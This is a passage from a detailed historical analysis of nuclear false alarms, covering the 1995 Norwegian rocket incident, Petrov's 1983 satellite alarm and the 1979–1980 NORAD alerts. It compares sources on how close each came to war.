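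Hoffman estimated that a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before the warheads landed had about eight minutes to decide. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, explain why he might have felt he had to decide in that time. Russia's missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles were its hardest weapons to destroy when hidden, but in the mid-1990s it was too poor to keep most of them hidden. It typically had two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field. About 40 more regiments, with nine missiles each, kept their trucks in garages, which were easier to destroy than silos. The General Staff apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack.

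This is a serious objection to Podvig's account, since a plan to ride out an attack makes sense only if enough weapons survive it. Whether the objection holds depends on how many weapons are enough. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, yet still counted on them to destroy 80 targets in the United States. He also describes a Russian submarine that carried 16 missiles with 64 warheads. Two such submarines at sea would have had 128 warheads, provided the American navy did not sink them first. Generals could draw different conclusions from these figures, depending on how nervous they were.

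Blair and colleagues also doubted that Russian equipment still worked as designed. Only a third of the modern warning radars worked. Command equipment sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason, and thieves trying to steal copper cable disrupted nuclear sites seven times in the autumn of 1996. Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who had worked with the command systems, told Hoffman about similar faults but said the main system could prevent an accidental launch.

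Blair and colleagues, like Pry, put the time needed to assess the rocket at about eight minutes, a few minutes short of the deadline for responding to an attack. The timeline printed beside their article continues with events labeled as fictional, from a Russian launch to the destruction of Washington.

Pry called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" because, he argued, no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase when a launch was possible and the leader believed the threat was real. Joseph Cirincione went further in his 2013 book *Nuclear Nightmares*. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by Russia Matters, that a global nuclear war almost started by mistake and that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin that he had to launch.

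The claim that generals urged Yeltsin to retaliate is the most frightening in the literature, but there is very little evidence for it. Cirincione presents it as a belief and names no witness in the passage. The closest Russian account is a 2018 article in Nezavisimaya Gazeta, in which Yeltsin is offered the option of retaliation and does not hurry. Offering that option is a normal part of such a procedure and is very different from urging him to use it.

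### The argument that it did not

Podvig's case rests on Russia's standard procedure rather than on Yeltsin's good sense. Even if the conference call took place, the procedure allowed the leaders to issue only the preliminary command, and no account of the incident suggests that they did. If they had, the General Staff would then have waited for explosions, which a research rocket could not produce. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, Podvig said the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

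If he is right, the deadline matters less than the popular accounts imply. In the few minutes left, Russia could still have fired before the supposed warhead arrived. Letting those minutes pass without a decision would not have triggered a launch, and no warhead would have hit Russia. A deadline like this is dangerous because it pushes a leader to decide on poor evidence.

Two earlier Soviet false alarms had also reached senior commanders, but neither started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. In January 1978, while showing a senior party official how the system worked, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.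 In March 1979 the system mistook the track of an American calibration missile for a real attack. Podvig concludes from accounts of the system that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and that operators knew the equipment was unreliable.

The weak point in this argument is the evidence for the rule about explosions. Khromov stated the rule most clearly, in handwritten notes in a copy of a book that Podvig edited. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project published two of these notes after Khromov's death. In one, he wrote that leaders could order retaliation "only after first nuclear explosions" on the territory of the country under attack. Yarynich's three conditions suggest the same rule, but they concern the crew of Perimeter. Moscow never made the rule public. Carnegie Endowment (2015) observed that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had explicitly declared a strategy of retaliating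 after an attack.

The rule was also a practice that no lock enforced. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone. Blair and colleagues write that Russian leaders and missile crews regularly practised making decisions within a few minutes. A frightened leadership could therefore have sent the preliminary command and then ordered a launch without waiting.

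Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, also dismissed the danger, but for a different reason. He told Hoffman that he saw "none at all", because no leader would ever launch on a warning of even a massive attack, let alone of one missile. Dvorkin later wrote as though this restraint might not be enough protection. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to give up launch on warning and to stop the related exercises. In the text that Carnegie (2015) posted on its Russian site, he saw no reason to believe that current strategies had abandoned launch on warning. He and Podvig both dismiss the danger in 1995, but they disagree about how Russia plans to fight a nuclear war.

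Even if Dvorkin is right about Russian planning, a launch in 1995 would have required Russia's leaders to take a single missile for the start of a war and fire back within minutes. Relations with the United States were good that year, and it had no evident reason to attack. A launch was possible, but Podvig's low rating of the danger seems closer to the truth than Pry's extreme one. It is much harder to say what happened in Moscow that morning.

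### Yeltsin's briefcase

Most popular accounts depend on Yeltsin having opened the briefcase during the flight, and the main evidence for that is his own statement. The day after the launch, he announced that he had used it for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". If he was watching live, he cannot literally have seen the beginning, because the radar had to detect the rocket and several officers had to forward the alarm before it reached him. His words would fit better if he had watched a recording, but he may also have been speaking loosely.

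Podvig's view has changed. In 2005 he wrote for PONARS Eurasia that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. By 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, though it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. In his 2025 paper he accepts that the information reached some command centre in Moscow, but says the circumstances strongly suggest that Yeltsin did not use the briefcase.

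Podvig gives two reasons. First, no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the briefcases were active that day. For this he relies on a 2015 study by Benoit Pelopidas, based on an oral history workshop about the incident. Second, there is evidence that somebody demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the following day. For this he cites a message Bruce Blair sent him in 2014. Blair had been among the most prominent people warning about the incident, so he had no obvious motive to play it down. But Podvig does not say how Blair knew, and a private message is weak evidence for rejecting a president's public statement.

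The evidence that the alarm reached the briefcase has weaknesses too. Devyanin designed the briefcase, so he knew how an alarm would reach it, but Hoffman does not say he was present during the incident. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote in 1997 that the system activated automatically up to the briefcase, had left the Foreign Ministry in 1992. Postol (2015) treats it as known that the military called Yeltsin and kept him informed until the rocket had passed its highest point, but they could have done this over an ordinary secure telephone.

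Yeltsin had reasons to tell the story. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and on 27 January the newspaper Kommersant suggested that he might have mentioned the briefcase on purpose, to remind the West, which was talking about Russia's military weakness, that Russia still had nuclear weapons. Hoffman found that many Russians dismissed the announcement as bravado meant to distract from the war. These motives explain why Yeltsin spoke about the briefcase in public, but a real alarm would have served them as well as a staged one.

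In 1997 Izvestia reported, citing unnamed "well-informed sources", that there was a proposal at the time of the alarm to put missile defence under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. The rocket gave the officers who would have lost out a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were. According to Russia Matters, the incident helped them to delay the transfer, which took place between 1997 and 1999. The Izvestia article appeared while the transfer was still a current issue, so its sources may have taken sides. The rivalry gave some officers a motive to give their superiors a dramatic account of the incident, but it does not show that they invented one.

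### Which forces went on alert

The reports about Russia's nuclear forces conflict even more. Hoffman, citing testimony to Congress and other sources, wrote that the rocket caused a heightened alert throughout the strategic forces. The only testimony he goes on to quote is from James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, and that it was "not a full strategic alert, but, at least, a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". That could describe senior officers asking urgent questions, and Woolsey named no unit that changed its readiness.

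Blair told Hoffman that a signal went to the strategic forces to increase their combat readiness, and that the crisis then ended. The Federation of American Scientists repeats this in nearly the same words and lists the Senate record among its sources, so it is not independent confirmation. Other accounts make stronger claims with less support. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Russian nuclear forces were on "high alert", and EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, also says they were on alert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* states that Russian submarines "scrambled", which the more detailed accounts by Hoffman, Blair and Podvig do not mention.

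However, Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch teams at missile bases, and the Russian newspaper Trud wrote in 2000 that the incident had no military consequences.

Blair and Sokov could both be right. Podvig thinks the General Staff can probably raise the readiness of forces and command centres before anyone issues a preliminary command, so a signal might have gone to headquarters and no further. Such signals do not always have much effect. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order for combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert, because officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake. The evidence for 1995 supports the claim that attention rose briefly at some headquarters, but not that submarines put to sea.

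### What launch on warning would change

Podvig's reassurance about 1995 would not apply if Russia adopted launch on warning. The first four steps of the procedure could stay the same, but the leaders would no longer wait for explosions between the preliminary command and the launch order. That wait filters out nearly all false alarms, because a research rocket can look like a missile on radar, but hardly anything can be mistaken for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

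Russia has publicly claimed the right to act on such an alarm. Its June 2020 nuclear doctrine, as quoted by Podvig, allows the use of nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 the government extended this to reliable data on "the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes aircraft and cruise missiles. The doctrine does not explicitly require the attacking weapons to be nuclear. It seems to require a threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, but Podvig finds the wording on this point unclear, and most likely deliberately so.

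Under the 2020 wording, it would have been unclear whether the radar track of the Norwegian rocket counted as reliable data. An officer could honestly have called the track reliable while misidentifying the rocket.

Podvig doubts that the practice has changed along with the text. A government can publish a sentence like this to make an attacker less certain of success, without making launch on warning its preferred option or even rewriting its procedures. In 2019 he was similarly skeptical of an interview in which President Putin said that aggressors would "simply perish", although he thought this sounded like launch on warning. His main argument is that, because of geography, even Russia's new radars and satellites cannot give its leaders enough time to decide, so the reasons for waiting are the same as in Soviet days.

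This is only partly convincing. The geography is the same, but the Soviet decision also rested on the inaccuracy of American missiles in the 1970s, which no longer applies. Hoffman's 1998 article already described the Trident II as highly accurate. A Russian planner who doubts that the silos would survive has more reason to launch early than his Soviet predecessor had, even if he has no more time to do so. On the website in 2019, Podvig's short answer to whether Russia had a launch-on-warning option was "we don't really know". In the 2025 paper he accepts that Russia has the technical capability, and that relying on it would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

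Political conditions have also changed. Postol pointed out in 2015 that tensions were very low when the Norwegian rocket flew, and that the same alarm during a crisis would have been far more dangerous. Podvig similarly argues that the people who handle alarms have been able to dismiss them partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. In February 2025, with the war in Ukraine in its fourth year, he judged hostility between Russia and the United States to be more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

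## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

A real rocket set off the 1995 alarm, but on 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles when nobody had launched anything. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellites' control centre, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. War probably did not depend on his decision, although many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

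### How the satellites looked for missiles

The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor to detect the heat of a burning rocket engine. The sensor could detect a plume against the blackness of space, but not against the Earth. The satellites therefore had to view the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would appear just above the edge of the planet. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile.

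To get this view, the engineers chose a long oval orbit that rose from about 600 kilometres to 39,700 kilometres. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day and could watch the missile fields for about six hours in every 24. Four satellites were enough for continuous coverage, but the full design had nine so that several could watch the same fields at once. The designers knew that sunlight, direct or reflected from clouds, could blind a satellite but was less likely to blind all of them together.

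Writers usually attribute the sideways view to poor Soviet sensors. Podvig thinks other reasons mattered about as much. The military needed the system to detect a massive attack by missiles based in the United States, not isolated launches or missiles from submarines. A satellite in a stationary orbit directly over America would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory. Early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years, so the more expensive launches to a stationary orbit were poor value.

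The shallow angle was also supposed to reduce glare, because sunlight reflected from the ground towards the satellite had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it.

### The state of the system in 1983

Oko had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that would destroy the satellite if it lost contact with the ground. By the time engineers removed these charges in 1983, 11 of 31 satellites had self-destructed.

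The military nevertheless accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when it seldom had more than two working satellites. The satellites were in orbits too far west to cover the operational missile fields, and were probably used to watch American test launches from California. The controllers did not move them into position until 1981.

Oko entered full service in December 1982 with seven satellites, enough for the first time to watch the missile fields continuously with some overlap. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that the system was not fully ready, and Podvig describes a programme plagued by software problems and broken spacecraft. In July 1983 a new satellite failed to reach its working orbit, and in August another stopped working after less than four months. Seven were still operating when the alarm sounded in September.

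### How sunlight became five missiles

The best-known explanation of the alarm comes from Forden and colleagues, who reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the missile fields and the sun. They think the satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where there were probably scattered clouds at high altitude. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite like mirrors. The clouds' height also meant that the light passed through less of the air that was supposed to dim it. The sensor received a bright infrared signal that resembled a missile plume, and the software reported a launch, then more launches as other clouds began to reflect the light.

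They present this as a guess, and the sun was too high for the straight line they describe from the satellite through Malmstrom to the sun. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, where the late-September sun is roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. Sunlight is still the likely cause, because the official inquiry also blamed the lighting, but its exact path remains uncertain.

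According to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched those from the first. If so, either the reflections reached several satellites at once, or the error lay in software that processed the data from all of them. In either case, the satellites' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because sensors can fail together, as explained earlier.

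### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov, 44, was a software engineer and the deputy head of the department that wrote Oko's combat algorithms. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the control centre, Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. According to Chatham House, he was covering for a sick colleague that night and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and the system reported one missile launched from the United States. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards Petrov's post on a mezzanine above the control room. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He later said his legs had felt like cotton.

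A few minutes later the system reported more launches, for a total of five, and the alarm changed to a "missile attack" warning. The console showed a reliability of "3", the highest grade, for the warning. Petrov was suspicious because he believed the system could not technically reach that grade in the conditions that night. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

Besides its main sensor, each satellite had smaller telescopes that sent wide-angle pictures to the ground. The crew also looked for the missiles in these pictures to check the computer's report. Podvig writes in his 2025 paper that the visual check did not confirm the launches, but Chatham House says that poor weather prevented the check. Seeing no plumes would have been strong evidence against an attack if the view was clear, but almost no evidence either way if it was obscured.

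Soviet radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. Even in a real attack, the radars would therefore have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes or so after a satellite alert. Physics Today lists the lack of radar detection among Petrov's reasons for doubt, but it could have been a strong reason only if he was still deciding when the missiles should have come into view. If he had already decided, it confirmed afterwards that he had been right.

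Petrov had to rely on what he knew about the system and about war. He thought the United States would not attack without warning, and that if it did attack, it would use far more than five missiles and more than one base. Oko was also new and had given false alarms before. He called the command centre of the early-warning army and reported a false alarm. In later interviews he spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut and put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

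### Whether he reported the alarm

The more careful accounts disagree about what Petrov did and who else received the computer's warning. Popular accounts often say he kept the alarm to himself, as though nobody else would have known about it.

| Account | How far the warning went | What Petrov did |
|---|---|---|
| Forden and colleagues | Possibly to the General Staff, automatically | "took no action" |
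| Chatham House | Disputed | Reported a false alarm to his superiors |
| Podvig, 2025 | To the early-warning army automatically, and apparently on to the General Staff | Reported a false alarm to the army's command centre |

The evidence, mainly Petrov's interviews with the journalist David Hoffman, favours the version in which he reported a false alarm. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence units and was the first to hear Petrov's report, later described the incident in his memoirs. Even Forden and colleagues write that Petrov's account suggests the General Staff was calling him for more information, which makes it unlikely that he said nothing. Podvig co-wrote that article, so his 2025 paper also corrects his own earlier description.

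Whether the warning itself reached the General Staff is less certain. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the GlobalSecurity website, also reports that the satellite data reached the warning system's command post, but says that the post sent no false warning any higher. Podvig infers from general accounts of the system that the alarm passed automatically through the whole chain, followed by the assessment that it was false. The two versions might describe different messages, since raw satellite data could have gone up the chain without the command post issuing a formal warning of attack.

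Rejecting a satellite warning was within Petrov's job, because his centre's task was to validate the warnings before the main command centre relied on them. Some writers nevertheless describe him as breaking the rules. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that he flagged the false alarm "despite protocol", and Chatham House writes that he acted in spite of standard procedure. He was still under pressure to accept the computer's assessment. Bruce Blair, who knew Petrov, thought he differed from other officers in not having learned to treat such assessments as final.

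### Had he confirmed the attack

Officers in the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could each have rejected the alarm even if Petrov had confirmed it. They knew that the satellites were unreliable, and could see as well as Petrov that the alarm showed only five missiles. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was prepared to treat it as a real attack, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help.

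But Podvig himself says that documentary evidence on Soviet accidents is virtually nonexistent, so we can conclude little from the lack of evidence about these officers. A confirmed alarm would also have looked more convincing to them than the raw one did to Petrov, because it would have come with the top reliability grade, a clean equipment check, and the endorsement of a man who worked on the software. In a 2013 interview, Petrov said that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack had they been on duty. If the officers above him had been trained in the same way, they might not have questioned the alarm either.

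The stronger argument is that the procedure gave the Soviet leaders time to find the mistake. Even if they had believed the alarm and sent the preliminary command, the General Staff was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions. About a quarter of an hour after the supposed launches, long before any explosions were due, the radars would have found no warheads.

Blair was much more pessimistic, arguing that Soviet leaders, with a couple of minutes to decide, would have ordered retaliation. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. His argument assumes that the leaders would have launched on warning, contrary to the practice Soviet insiders described. Chatham House makes a similar assumption when it writes that the alarm could "very easily" have resulted in nuclear war, since it reports in the same study that the Soviet posture was believed to be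 launch under attack rather than launch on warning.

Still, frightened leaders may abandon a practice, and by September 1983 Soviet leaders had feared a nuclear strike for some time. In a secret 1981 speech, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, made it his agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for such a strike. In the resulting operation, RYaN, agents abroad looked for signs of one, and their inflated reports led to demands for more. Andropov became the Soviet leader in 1982. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme of missile defence in space. In June, according to the National Security Archive (2013), Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" through miscalculation. On 1 September a Soviet fighter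 shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Leaders in this state would have been more inclined to believe a confirmed alarm than leaders in calmer times. But the Soviet documents show that senior officials feared an American first strike only "to varying degrees", and much of that fear concerned an attack under cover of NATO exercises later that autumn. Petrov lived through the same tension and still considered a sudden attack unlikely.

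Waiting for explosions also protected only against retaliation for an attack that had not happened. It would not have stopped Soviet leaders from striking first if they had decided that war was coming anyway. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the danger in those years was that they might reason this way. Podvig replies, in effect, that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces.

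A more plausible danger is that a confirmed alarm would have led Moscow to raise the readiness of its forces. The United States might have noticed and responded, giving each side a real reason to worry about the other. No source shows that this was close to happening. Petrov removed that risk early, without knowing how his superiors would react. He deserves praise for that, even without the claim that he alone prevented a war.

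### The inquiry and the repairs

The military took the incident more seriously than most false alarms and appointed a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. According to Podvig, who relies on Votintsev's memoirs, the commission found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports more specifically that the program meant to filter out reflections from clouds had failed to do so. The designers had therefore foreseen that such reflections could be a problem.

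Petrov's superiors first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward. They later reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm and moved him to another post. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He told a Russian newspaper in 2004 that if they had decorated him, somebody else would have had to take the blame, above all the prominent scientists who had built the system. His explanation is self-interested but plausible, since the commission itself found that the fault was in the software.

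Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also began keeping an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. It watched the missile fields from a different direction, so sunlight was unlikely to cause a false alarm on it and the other satellites at the same moment. Podvig shows that this plan predated the 1983 alarm, since the Soviet government had applied for the orbital position in 1981, with operations due to start in 1982. The alarm may still have made the satellite more urgent, and Forden and colleagues treat it as a probable response.

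These repairs could not make the satellites and the radars fully independent, because the sun also disturbed the radars. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* lists warnings that solar radio noise caused at a station near Riga in April 1980 and at two other stations in December 1982.

### What Petrov knew that the computer did not

The software compared infrared light with a stored missile pattern and had no data on its own past faults. Petrov knew that Oko had gone into service early, and he had been correcting its errors for weeks, so he took a perfect reliability grade from it as a sign of a fault.

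Petrov's Soviet training had also taught him that in a real attack the Americans would fire hundreds of missiles at once, to destroy as many Soviet weapons as possible before they could be used. Five missiles would have started a war and left most of those weapons intact. Chatham House points out that a programmer could have written a rule about the number of missiles into the software. Writing rules in advance for every unusual situation is much harder, and nobody had written one for this situation.

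Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack if it was small. A rogue commander or a fault might have launched a few missiles, or the enemy might have planned to begin with a few, as in the blinding attack that Russian planners feared in 1995. Faced with five real missiles, Petrov would have seen the same suspicious "3" on his console, and he would still have distrusted the satellites and believed that nobody starts a war with five missiles. A clear picture from the telescopes might have changed his mind, but in bad weather only the radars could have done so, about 15 minutes before the warheads landed.

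The harm from mistaking a real attack for a false alarm would have depended on Soviet strategy. Five or more warheads could have killed a vast number of people, and a late warning would have left less time to shelter anyone. But the warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the Soviet Union could still have retaliated if it had planned to ride out an attack. The mistake would have been more serious under a policy of launch on warning, especially if the first few missiles were aimed at the country's leaders or its radars.

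## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American false alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the computers and communications equipment between the sensors and the commanders, whereas Petrov's came from satellites that had detected sunlight. In November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens, and in June a faulty chip put twos where there should have been zeros in routine messages. Officers doubted each alarm within minutes because no satellite or radar had detected anything, but by then bomber crews had started their engines or fighters had taken off.

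### Four command posts and three conferences

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, had its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, where it collected data from all the warning sensors. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

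The other posts did not depend entirely on NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the satellites and the new coastal radars for detecting submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the data from those sensors. However, the radars for detecting land-based missiles coming over the Arctic sent their data only to NORAD.

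When something looked like a threat, the four posts held a conference call, of which there were three levels:

- A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers to evaluate the data.
- A *threat assessment conference* added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off measures to protect forces and commanders.
- A *missile attack conference* brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

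Under SAC's own procedure, its duty controller could send crews to their bombers and tankers and have them start the engines without waiting for a conference, because a missile from a nearby submarine might leave only minutes to get the aircraft away.

### A test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display (his report is attached to William Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

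Engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the regular display for reasons nobody fully established. Press reports said that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a Space Force article by Smith, says that the testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. That may be right, but after four months of investigation NORAD's commander wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure. In the same letter, released by the National Security Archive, he left open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame.

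The Pentagon immediately called a threat assessment conference. NORAD scrambled ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off without the president or the defence secretary.

Meanwhile, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed within a minute that the data made no sense. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had found none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Both systems were working. According to Brown, the conference conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data ran for three. A heading in a later National Security Archive release says NORAD concluded after eight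 minutes that an attack *was* under way, which contradicts both accounts and looks like a mistake.

Accounts also differ on whether American nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Forden writes that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. This is compatible with Brown's account if no order to raise their readiness followed. "Full alert" is probably an exaggeration, because although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, others in the government could easily have exposed a false statement about the alert.

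The Soviet leadership learned of the false alarm from the newspapers, if not earlier. On 14 November Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. The United States officially replied three weeks later, calling the letter "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft reply was insulting. He did not blame the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

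### Twos in place of zeros

The 1980 fault began with a safety check in which NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that its lines to them were open. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including fields for the numbers of submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles. Normally, these fields contained only zeros.

A device called a multiplexer put the results from NORAD's main computer into this format. One of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began to fail intermittently and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors affected random digits at random command posts, so the numbers kept changing and no two posts saw the same attack.

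Computers store a digit as a pattern of ones and zeros, or bits, and the usual patterns for 0 and 2 differ in only one bit. A chip that set this bit wrongly would therefore turn zeros into twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that the official explanation does not quite account for two of the numbers displayed, 6 and 9,000, because each would have required two wrong bits in the same digit.

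The displays below come mostly from a memo to Carter by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | none | 9,000 missiles, briefly | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 intercontinental missiles | 200 submarine missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted" | none | none |
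| 6 June | 2,000 intercontinental missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles | none |

NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data did not pass through the multiplexer. This helped, since the people responsible for judging whether an attack was real never saw the false numbers. But it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The first false display, on 28 May, disappeared so quickly that nobody called a conference or alerted any forces, though NORAD began an investigation. The next lasted long enough for people to act on it.

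Podvig reconstructed the alarm of 3 June from the Senate report, Brown's memo and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The sources disagree on some details, and the times below are approximate and in Washington time.

- **02:25.** SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. By the Senate's account, SAC called NORAD, which said that it had no sign of a launch.
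- **02:27.** SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **02:28 to 02:29.** NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.
- **02:31.** SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- **02:37 to 02:39.** The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and its duty officer called a missile display conference.
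- **02:40.** NORAD assessed the information as false.
- **02:49.** The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference.
- **02:51.** The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
- **02:54.** NORAD formally answered "no" to the question of an attack.
- **02:57 to 02:58.** The conference ended, and a minute later SAC ended its alert.

The president's emergency command aircraft also taxied into position near Washington, but a senior officer ordered it to stay on the ground.

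The crews had good reason to doubt the alarms. Officers told Senate investigators that they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different things. Brown adds that the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's output, so each duty officer knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

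It is therefore odd that the alarm lasted for half an hour and rose to the second level of conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had already given its answer more than once. Under ordinary procedure, the conference also prompted the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft, at least eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

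### The repeat on 6 June

To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. It also installed a program meant to recognise the error and stop it from spreading. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program did not catch it in time.

SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines. Two minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon called a missile display conference. Within another two minutes, NORAD had formally rejected the warning and the conference had ended. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that officers did not go on to a threat assessment conference this time and that the president's command aircraft did not move.

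False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC waited until they stopped and ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display. Podvig thinks that keeping crews in their aircraft was hard to justify when everyone knew the system was producing errors. It was an easy precaution in case a real attack arrived during the false one, but the officers could see from the direct sensor data whether one had.

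### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous story about these alarms appears in *From the Shadows* (1996), the memoir of former CIA director Robert Gates, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, called him to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour.

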